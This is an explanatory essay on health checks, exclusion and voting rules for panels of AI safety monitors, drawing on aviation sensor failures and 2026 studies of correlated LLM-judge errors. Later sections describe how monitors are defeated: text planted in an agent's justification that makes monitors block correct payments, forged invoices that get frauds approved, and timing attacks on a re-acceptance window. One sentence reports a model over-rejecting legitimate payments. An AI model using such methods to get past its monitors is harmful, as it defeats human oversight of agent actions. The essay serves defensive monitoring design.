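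OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that if one layer of protection fails, others help prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. That principle doesn't specify how many layers must be working for a run to continue. A firm rule could pause a run whenever the latest health-check result from its monitor is missing or too old. The run would then pause if the monitor crashed, even if the monitor raised no alert.

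## When the health check itself is wrong

Exclusion, minimum panel sizes and automatic pauses all depend on health checks, which can pass a failed component or fail a healthy one. A check can also readmit a failed component before anyone has repaired it. The choice between a fixed panel and exclusion depends largely on how often these errors happen.

### How good a check has to be

Take two components that each work throughout a given period with probability R and fail independently. Both work with probability R². Exactly one fails with probability 2R(1 − R), and the system then survives only if it detects the failure, identifies the right component and excludes it. The probability that it does all this is the coverage, c. If a failed component that stays in use always defeats the pair, the pair's reliability is

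R² + 2cR(1 − R)

With R = 0.99, the pair fails with probability 0.0001 if coverage is perfect (c = 1), 0.0003 if c = 0.99, and 0.002 if c = 0.9. The pair therefore fails about 20 times as often with a check that misses one failure in ten as it would with a perfect check.

At c = 0.5 the formula reduces to R, so the second component adds nothing, because the health check is no better than a coin toss at choosing between two components that disagree. At c = R the formula becomes 3R² − 2R³, the reliability of a 2-of-3 majority. Two components with exclusion are therefore more reliable than three with a vote only if c is greater than R.

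The more reliable the components are, the better the health check must be for the pair to outperform the 2-of-3 vote. With R = 0.9 and a check with 95% coverage, the pair has a failure probability of 1.9%, compared with 2.8% for the vote. With R = 0.999 and the same check, the pair fails over 30 times as often as the vote.

Adding components doesn't make up for poor coverage. Suppose a system of n components survives as long as at least one works and the system has excluded every one that failed. Each component either works or fails and is out of use with probability R + c(1 − R). Subtracting the case in which all of them have failed gives a reliability of

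(R + c(1 − R))ⁿ − (c(1 − R))ⁿ

The table shows the probability of failure for R = 0.99.

| Components | c = 1 | c = 0.99 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

With 90% coverage, every component after the second makes the system less reliable, because it adds another failure that the check might miss.

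Voting among the components that remain after exclusion removes most of this problem. If three components vote and the system excludes any that it detects have failed, the vote overrides the first failure even if the check misses it. If a second component fails, the system keeps working as long as the check caught both failures. With R = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this system fails with probability 0.00006, compared with 0.0003 for three components with voting alone and 0.003 for three with exclusion alone.

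The assumption that one missed failure defeats the system is too strict for monitors. The effect depends largely on how many alarms are needed to block a command. Suppose C is stuck on "clear" and the health check wrongly excludes A and keeps C. If one alarm is now enough, the panel misses only the 10% of dangerous commands that B misses, compared with 19% if all three monitors had stayed in a 2-of-3 vote. If the software still requires two alarms, the panel can't block anything, because C never raises one.

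Operators rarely know the coverage c precisely, because good components seldom fail. To estimate it, they can break components on purpose and count how many the system excludes. Showing with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99% takes about 300 such trials without a miss. The result applies only to the kinds of failure they created.

### A Boeing 777 uses a failed sensor again

A check can also identify a failure correctly and exclude the right component, but later fail to keep it excluded. This happened on a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007).

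As the aircraft climbed through 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed warning. The display then showed the aircraft near its maximum speed and near a stall at the same time. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle increased thrust. He pulled the thrust levers back by hand, and the nose rose again. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

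The false data came from a unit that supplies the flight controls with measurements such as speed and acceleration. It contained six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, so that it could lose some of them and keep working. The failure developed over four years:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one gave high readings. The unit detected the failure and excluded it.
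2. The aircraft stored a record of the failure, but the unit's software didn't read that record when it started up. After someone had switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on, the software that chose sensors for the flight controls no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as failed.
3. This had no noticeable effect while accelerometer 6 was working.
4. On 1 August 2005, about a second before the upset, accelerometer 6 failed. The unit excluded it and at the same moment started using accelerometer 5 again.

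The unit had therefore detected both failures correctly. Its navigation outputs, such as position and ground speed, were unaffected. Only the calculations for the flight controls used the bad sensor, so one part of the unit relied on a component that another part had excluded.

Every version of the software contained the programming error, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress it. Version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error. From then on, the software could also bring a component back into use after a temporary fault if it detected no further fault.

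Nobody found the error during certification because no test combined a sensor stuck at a high value, a restart and a second large failure. The manufacturer's records showed that two accelerometers had also failed in each of four other units in service, but there were no reports of false output because those sensors hadn't failed at similarly high values.

The ATSB found that a function in the flight computer and a separate backup unit together prevented a more severe upset. The computer used middle-value selection for some measurements and compared the main unit's accelerations with those from the backup unit. Boeing had added this function to moderate false outputs from the main unit, and kept it even after analysis and tests during development indicated that such outputs couldn't occur. After the incident, Boeing advised airlines not to fly with the backup unit out of order, which the rules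 had previously allowed.

### Why the failed sensor stayed on board

Replacing the unit at any time after June 2001 would have prevented the upset, but no rule required it. The first failure in a group of parts produced a maintenance message, which technicians could read on a terminal while the aircraft was on the ground. Only a second failure in the same group produced a message to the pilots, and the airline then had three days to replace the unit.

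Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to act on the first message "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Some removed the unit immediately, and others waited for the second message. Waiting made sense if failed parts stayed excluded permanently, because the unit carried spare parts so that airlines could postpone repairs. Reactor operators typically have 48 hours to deal with a failed channel, but the failed accelerometer stayed in the unit for 1,510 days.

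The message also didn't show how much of the unit's spare capacity had been lost. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but neither produced any message beyond the one recorded in 2001, so anyone reading the terminal would have seen the same message after three failures as after one.

Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that hiding the failures from the pilots made the upset harder to handle. They call this masking, although the unit had identified the failed sensor and excluded it. Boeing's other aircraft types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 had none because its designers expected the redundant sensors to prevent the situation. The crew didn't know which instruments to believe, although the standby instruments and the displays of pitch and roll were correct.

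Johnson and Holloway don't object to redundancy, and point out that the backup unit probably helped avert something worse. They recommend giving crews some view of what the software is hiding whenever designers can't guarantee that it will cope. They also observe that designers may underestimate the defences they build, as Boeing nearly did with middle-value selection.

Within weeks of the upset, the American aviation regulator ordered airlines to reinstall version 3 of the software. The manufacturer then wrote version 8 and tested it by making several internal parts fail and switching the power off and on.

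### Qantas 72 and the 1.2-second gap

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas 72 twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The first time, at 37,000 feet, almost everyone who wasn't strapped in or holding on was thrown to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) traces both movements to false data from one of three identical units and a gap in how the flight computers checked it.

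The data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both drift from the true value, and a comparison would then reject sensor 1 even if it was the most accurate. Airbus therefore had the computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead of the median of all three, and protected that average in several ways:

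- The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than a second, they excluded its source for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored the current values of both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3.
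- At other times, they limited how fast the average could change.

If a fault lasted, the computers excluded its source after one second, before they returned to using current values. A single short spike ended while they were still using the old average. But if one spike started the 1.2-second period of using that average and another was present when the period ended, the computers accepted the second spike as genuine.

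Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation. The true angle was 2.3 degrees, and the false value from unit 1 was 50.6 degrees, so the average jumped to 26 degrees. The computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to lower the nose. Stall protection accounted for 4 of those degrees, and a correction for high-speed flight accounted for the other 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

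Since the other two units were working normally, the median of the three values would have stayed near 2.3 degrees. Airbus had a good reason not to use the median all the time, but it could have had the algorithm repeat the comparison before accepting the first new value. The second spike would then have started another 1.2-second period. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

The unit's built-in tests didn't catch the fault either. They could detect almost every potential problem, but none was designed for this kind of error, in which the unit probably attached one measurement's label to another's value. The unit marked its data on the aircraft's orientation as invalid but kept sending the angle of attack as valid. The flight computers judged the two groups of data separately, so they kept using one half of the unit when the other half was known to be faulty. A designer could treat a fault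 in one half as a reason to test the other.

Another health check excluded computers that were working. Each flight computer had two channels that calculated the same commands and compared the results. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, and during the first dive their results differed for long enough to count as a fault. The check therefore removed computer 1 from control of the elevators. Computer 3 took over but was removed for the same reason, so control passed to computer 2.

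The crew followed the instructions on their screen and reset computer 3. The second dive came 37 seconds later, and computers 2 and 3 failed the same kind of comparison. Each replacement had used the same algorithm on the same bad data. The check had found a real disagreement but excluded the computers and left the faulty unit in use.

The ATSB knew of no other case in which this gap had affected an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The faulty behaviour had appeared three times in over 128 million hours of unit operation, but two of those involved the same unit, which had produced the same kind of spikes in September 2006, two years before the accident. Restarting a unit with this fault made it work normally again, so normal operation after a restart was little evidence that the fault wouldn't return.

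Rarity is also less reassuring for an AI monitor, because someone may attack it deliberately. Random spikes seldom come 1.2 seconds apart, but an attacker can aim for the moment when the system stops ignoring a monitor if they know how long that takes and that the system accepts the next verdict unchecked.

### Two frozen sensors and one that moves

Airbus already knew of another weakness when it developed the A330 and A340. If two sensors gave similar false values at the same time, the computers would reject the correct third value and average the two false ones. Airbus considered this extremely improbable. Seven weeks after Qantas 72, two sensors froze on an A320, a smaller Airbus with a related design.

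The flight from Perpignan, in southern France, was to check the aircraft's systems before the lessee returned it to Air New Zealand. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was level at 32,000 feet and stayed fixed until the end of the flight. The crew later flew slowly to check the protection that should prevent a stall. They lost control, and all seven people on board died when the aircraft crashed into the sea.

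FlightGlobal reports that a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors. At least two of the three took in water, which froze at cruising altitude. The crew didn't know ice had blocked the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report.

*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident, states that the blockage disabled the stall protection. No ordinary comparison of the sensors could have restored it, even with a correct reading from the third. If two sensors are stuck at similar low angles while the true angle rises, the median of the three is one of the stuck values. Excluding the value that differs most removes the only correct one. With either method, the system uses an angle that is too low and doesn't lower the nose.

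In 2014, two blocked sensors on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, in Spain, had the opposite effect. EASA's *Navigation*, a safety directive from the European aviation regulator, explains that the sensors became blocked during a climb and activated the stall protection as the aircraft's speed increased relative to the speed of sound. The protection then continuously commanded the nose down. Because the angle at which the protection acts depends on speed, the same frozen value can produce a false "clear" in slow flight and a false "alarm" in fast flight.

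*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes how the computers on that flight had already excluded the third source of air data. The pilots could fly level only by holding the control stick two thirds of the way back. They first turned off the third source, which changed nothing. They then turned off the second, which left the computers with too few sources, so the computers switched to a simpler mode without the protection. The pilots could then engage the autopilot again.

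Health checks can even create a false agreement of this kind. *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), a mandatory directive from the inspection company Bureau Veritas, concerns a test command for the A320's sensors. The command could put two sensors at high angles at the same time, which could make the computers lower the nose. Airlines had to disconnect two wires so that the command no longer reached sensors 2 and 3. A system should therefore test one component at a time.

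### Keeping a failed component out

The 777's software should have read a failure record that already existed. A monitoring system can fail in the same way if the program that collects the verdicts keeps its list of excluded monitors only in working memory. When that program restarts, the list is empty and the program includes a broken monitor's verdicts again. The list therefore has to be in storage that survives a restart, and every program that uses the verdicts has to read the same list.

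The record also has to identify the source of the fault. Many cloud systems give a program a new name each time they restart it, so an exclusion list that contains only the name "monitor-C-17" won't exclude the same faulty monitor when it returns as "monitor-C-18". If the fault is in a graphics processor, the record should name that processor. If the fault is in a prompt, the record should contain the prompt's hash, and the system should exclude every monitor that uses that prompt.

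When the list is missing or unreadable, it is safer to exclude every monitor until it passes its tests, so that an interrupted update or a full disk can't re-admit a broken one. If a monitor takes two seconds per command, 80 test commands take less than three minutes, and the monitors can run their tests at the same time.

### What re-admission should require

A monitor that the system has just excluded needs a harder test than one in regular use, because it is much more likely to be faulty. Suppose there is an even chance that C still misses half of all dangerous commands after a restart. The short test described earlier, with ten dangerous and ten harmless commands, passes a monitor with this fault 17% of the time and a healthy one 98.6% of the time. If C passes, the chance that it is still faulty is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.986), or about 15%. With 40 commands of each kind, that chance falls to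 about 1 in 900.

If only one monitor in 1,000 has this fault, as might be true during routine testing, passing the short test reduces the chance that a monitor has it to about 1 in 5,700. That is probably good enough for a monitor in regular use, but not for one that has just failed.

The test should also match the reason for the exclusion. If C missed its deadlines under heavy traffic, one correct answer to a test command on an idle server is weak evidence that it has recovered. An intermittent fault needs a longer trial, in which C receives both real and test commands but the system doesn't count its verdicts. At one dangerous test command a minute, about 17 hours is enough to reveal even a small decline.

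Such caution leaves the panel smaller while C is away. If every brief network fault led to a 17-hour trial, the panel might often have too few members. A reasonable compromise is to re-admit C automatically after the first short fault, once it passes the test, and to require a person's approval if the same fault returns within, say, a month. The system also has to keep its count of earlier faults across restarts.

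Operators can rehearse the 777's sequence on a copy of the system. They break C, wait for the system to exclude it, restart the collecting software and then break B. If C's output affects any decision after that, the exclusion didn't last. Testing each step separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Showing exclusions without flooding people with warnings

No one will repair a component until someone knows it is out of use. The 777 recorded the first failure where only technicians would see it. On the A330, the pilots got no warning or caution message when the flight computers rejected a source.

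But more warnings can make matters worse. On Qantas Flight 72, new messages kept appearing at the top of the pilots' list, and false stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The pilots couldn't work through the messages or silence the sounds, which they described as a significant distraction.

For a panel of monitors, a permanent display is more useful than a stream of alerts. It can list each excluded monitor, why and when it was excluded, and the current voting rule. Each new failure should add a line, even if an earlier one is still listed, and the system should alert someone only when the list changes or a repair deadline passes.

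### Limiting the harm from a mistaken check

Since no check catches everything, the aggregation rule should limit how much any one component can affect the result, even a component that has passed the check. The 777's flight computer had such a limit, and it helped even though the sensor unit's own exclusion had failed. The A330 limited sudden changes most of the time, but not for the first value after the 1.2-second period, when the source of that value was most in doubt. The limit should be strictest when a component returns.

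A larger panel can provide this limit. Suppose A, B and D work under a 2-of-3 rule and the system re-admits C too early, changing the rule to 2-of-4. If C is stuck on "clear", two of the other three must still raise an alarm to block a command, so the panel still misses 2.8% of dangerous commands. If C is stuck on "alarm", any one of the other three can block a command, so the panel blocks about 6% of harmless commands, and users will soon complain.

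The same mistake does more harm when only A and B are in service under a 1-of-2 rule. If the system re-admits C while C is stuck on "clear" and returns to 2-of-3, the share of dangerous commands it misses rises from 1% to 19%. Until C has completed a longer trial, the system can keep the 1-of-2 rule for A and B and record C's verdicts without counting them.

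## When healthy components are wrong together

Monitor B was working normally when it let the database deletion through. A single mistake like this does little harm if the other monitors catch the command. But several working monitors can make the same mistake for the same reason, and exclusion can't help then because none of them has failed a check.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect of common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several components fail together. The 61508 Association explains that, in this model, a fraction β of each component's failures affects all the components at once, as if there were only one component, and the rest are independent.

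Suppose each of three components fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of each component's failures come from causes shared by all three (β = 0.1). All three then fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each also fails independently with probability 0.009, so at least two do so with probability 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or about 0.00024. A 2-of-3 rule therefore fails with probability of about 0.0012, and shared causes account for about 80% of that.

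| Share of failures that strike all components (β) | 2-of-3 rule fails | 3-of-5 rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

Going from three components to five makes failure about 30 times rarer if the components have no shared causes of failure, but it reduces failures by less than a fifth if β, the fraction of component failures that come from shared causes, is 0.1.

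Better health checks have the same limit. Even if a perfect check excluded every component that failed independently, and the system needed only one working component, its failure probability would only drop from 0.0012 to 0.001.

A check helps much more if it detects the shared cause. Suppose either of two channels can perform the safety function alone, each has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1). If only a yearly test reveals failures, both channels are down from a shared cause 0.44% of the time. If diagnostics reveal those failures immediately and repairs take eight hours, the figure drops to 0.0008%.

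The 61508 Association notes that when technicians test channels on different days and find a fault in one, they need to test all the others for the same fault. Likewise, if monitor C fails its test commands, the operators should test A and B immediately.

### How often AI monitors make the same mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to wrong verdicts. Each monitor in the running example misses 10% of dangerous commands. If half of those misses come from a blind spot that all three share, the 2-of-3 vote misses 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if the monitors err independently. Adding monitors with the same blind spot can't bring this below 5%. The three monitors also unanimously clear 5% of dangerous commands instead of 0.1%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a command is safe.

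Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models that judge which of two answers is better. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) by giving each model two different prompts. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together, averaged 0.21. With an average correlation of ρ, n judges carry about as much information as

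n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is about 3.5 for these ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses the same formula. The average correlation in its main test was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, but the annotators often disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

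Using models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Across all the leading models tested, those from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did.

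The leading models shared far fewer errors with the small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding less similar judges can therefore add information, but they can also outvote better judges if they are weaker.

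*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for mixed panels. The researchers formed all 20 possible panels of three from six small models and had them judge answers from five other models. For answers from several of those five, the mixed panels' alarms were more reliable than alarms from three copies of one model. An answer that most of the panel flagged was up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as an average answer. The researchers recommend the method for choosing which answers need a closer look, but don't consider it a complete guardrail.

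### Weighting votes for shared errors

Designers who know which monitors err together can give less weight to those monitors' agreement, but the benefit has been small in some tests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting rule depends on the pattern of shared error. They therefore used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule, and the result was a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets.

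*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a much larger improvement for panels of validators that approve an agent's changes to cloud systems. The system limits how many validators may use the same model family, weights votes by past reliability, and gives some specialist validators a veto. It also estimates how correlated the validators' errors are, and assumes a high correlation when validators share a model family and no better evidence is available.

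A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing for correlation, because the panel also had more votes and vetoes. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and left ambiguous ones out of the safety results.

All the validators in that design also read a record of evidence compiled by the agent that proposes the change. A false measurement in that record can mislead every validator, even if they use different models.

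### Counting sources of evidence

In another paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) address this problem by counting the fewest underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved. Suppose an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers read the same outdated measurement. The count is one, because that single fault could produce all three approvals, even if the three reviewers used different models.

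The running example has the same weakness if all three monitors consult the same list of files, because an outdated list can lead them all to clear the deletion of the customer database. Adding a fourth and fifth monitor wouldn't help if a command still needs only two clears to run, because any two monitors that could clear the deletion before still can.

He and Yu prove this for approval rules in general and test the mechanism in simulations, not on real reviewers. Their count also requires a complete list of shared causes. Each newly discovered connection can lower the count but never raise it, so an incomplete list can make the panel look safer than it is.

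Independent evidence may also be scarce. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, examined 70,966 people, organisations and other entities on sanctions lists. When they counted lists from the same authority as one source, about 15% of the entities had three or more sources, and about three quarters had only one. None of the 450 software packages they checked had three independent records of origin. A package's build record and the link to its code are not independent, because both depend on GitHub and one compromise could falsify both.

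Pandey and colleagues' system refuses an action when the independent evidence is insufficient, and it requires a separate trusted record for any field with only one source. But the same model extracts the values from every source, so a systematic reading error could still make all the sources appear to agree.

### Zanolini's experiment on payment approvals

Zanolini tested whether counting sources works better than counting votes. In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors decide whether the payment goes ahead. The correct account and amount appear in three places: the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's online portal.

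Four small open-weight models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) each checked the three sources separately, which made twelve monitors. Each monitor saw the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's written justification and one source. A refusal, an unreadable reply or a server error counted as non-approval.

After a pilot contradicted the original theory, Zanolini revised it and pre-registered a second study, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data. This study used 84 kinds of attack and 6,560 test cases with new payments. Some attacks were designed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct payment blocked. Only 85 of about 112,000 verdicts were unusable, so almost all the wrong verdicts came from monitors that were running and responding normally.

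A forged invoice fooled only the monitors that read it. Text planted in the justification, which all twelve monitors read, almost never got a fraud approved, but it was effective at blocking correct payments. A planted note might claim that the supplier was under investigation. The strongest notes stopped eight to ten of the twelve monitors from approving.

A simple vote can't handle both errors. A forged invoice can produce four false approvals, so a safe threshold must be at least five. But a note that makes eight monitors reject a correct payment leaves only four approvals, so the system blocks the payment. Zanolini's rule approves a payment if the approvals are based on at least two different sources. One approval based on the invoice and one based on the portal are enough, but four based only on the invoice are not.

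The table shows the results on attacks that had not been used to choose the rules' settings.

| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 33% | 0.1% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 57% | 0% |
| All 12 approve | 99% | 0% |

The weighted vote performed best among the rules that counted votes. Most of the correct payments were under attack, so these figures don't predict how many correct payments a company would block on an ordinary day.

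### The attack that broke the rule

One blocking attack left all the remaining approvals dependent on a single source, although Zanolini had also predicted that none would. A note written to fool Gemma made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments at least half the time. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice.

If somebody forged the invoice, the same two monitors could approve a fraudulent payment. The system would then receive identical verdicts for a payment it should make and one it should block, so no rule for combining them could decide both cases correctly. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result for the twelve monitors, and did so.

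The study plan also included a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the entry in the accounting system. The notes can't mislead it because it doesn't interpret them, although a forged entry would. Under the attack that had defeated the twelve monitors, the rule engine supplied an approval from a second source. With it on the panel, the source-counting rule could handle every attack in the main study and blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule.

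Hiding the agent's justification from the monitors also worked. With it hidden, the blocking notes raised no model's error rate more than five percentage points above normal.

In additional tests that were not pre-registered, three leading models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) ignored nearly all the planted notes. For these models, a 2-of-3 vote with one monitor on each source worked as well as counting sources. The source-counting rule therefore helps most when attackers can persuade some of the monitors but not others.

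Opus had a different weakness. An attacking model had refused to write a deceptive note, and its refusal ended up in the invoice email as the attack text. In a follow-up test, Opus treated the refusal as a sign of tampering and rejected 30% of correct payments. A rule that needs only two of the three sources can tolerate this caution about one of them.

### What the experiment can't settle

Zanolini used invented suppliers and one type of task. The three sources were independent by design, so a forged invoice could never have reached the monitors that read the portal. The shared justification almost never got a fraud approved, which is a more informative finding but covers only the attacks in the experiment. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks in the main study, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded. The monitors' instructions may also have contributed to the low approval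 rate, because Zanolini had revised them after early tests in which some monitors approved plain frauds.

The advantage over vote counting also varied. Zanolini left out the attacks aimed at one model family when choosing the rules' settings, then tested the rules on those attacks. The advantage was between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points, and in three of the four cases it was below the five points that the study plan had set as a meaningful difference.

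Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, three rule engines could do this job without any AI. Models are more useful for text and for judgements that a simple comparison can't make, but the experiment gives less evidence about those. It also gives little evidence about actions that can be checked against only one source, which may include many file deletions.

### Whether diversity can replace health checks

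Skipping health checks is risky even with a varied panel, because the working monitors won't always outvote a failed one. Under the source-counting rule, a fraud with a forged invoice needs only one more false approval, from a monitor on another source, to pass. In the experiment, such stray approvals occurred in about 0.1% of fraud cases. If a monitor that reads the portal became stuck on "approve", it would supply the second approval every time.

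A stricter version of the rule requires at least two approvals from outside any one source. It eliminated the stray approvals but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Excluding the stuck monitor would block far fewer correct payments, provided a health check detects that it is stuck.

The running example allows a direct comparison. The table shows the share of dangerous commands that the panel misses.

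| Monitors' misses | All three working | C stuck on "clear" and still counted | C excluded, one alarm enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 19% | 1% |
| Half shared by all three | 5.8% | 15% | 5.3% |

With C stuck, a diverse panel without health checks misses 19% of dangerous commands, a panel with health checks but shared blind spots misses 5.3%, and a panel with both diversity and health checks misses 1%. While C is still counted, the diverse panel does worse than the one with shared blind spots, because A and B must both raise an alarm and monitors with different blind spots are less likely to catch the same command.

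Diversity also makes failures harder to identify because, even when nothing is wrong, different models disagree more often than copies of one model do. Operators therefore have to rely more on test commands with known answers.

If the operators give those same test commands to every monitor, the results can also reveal shared blind spots. Out of 1,000 dangerous test commands, about one would get past all three monitors if their misses were independent, and about 50 would if half their misses were shared. The operators could then look for a feature those commands have in common, such as a particular way of disguising data theft, and add a monitor or rule that catches it.

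The sources need health checks too. If the supplier's portal shows last month's data, the system should exclude the portal and all approvals based on it, and require the invoice and the accounting record to agree.
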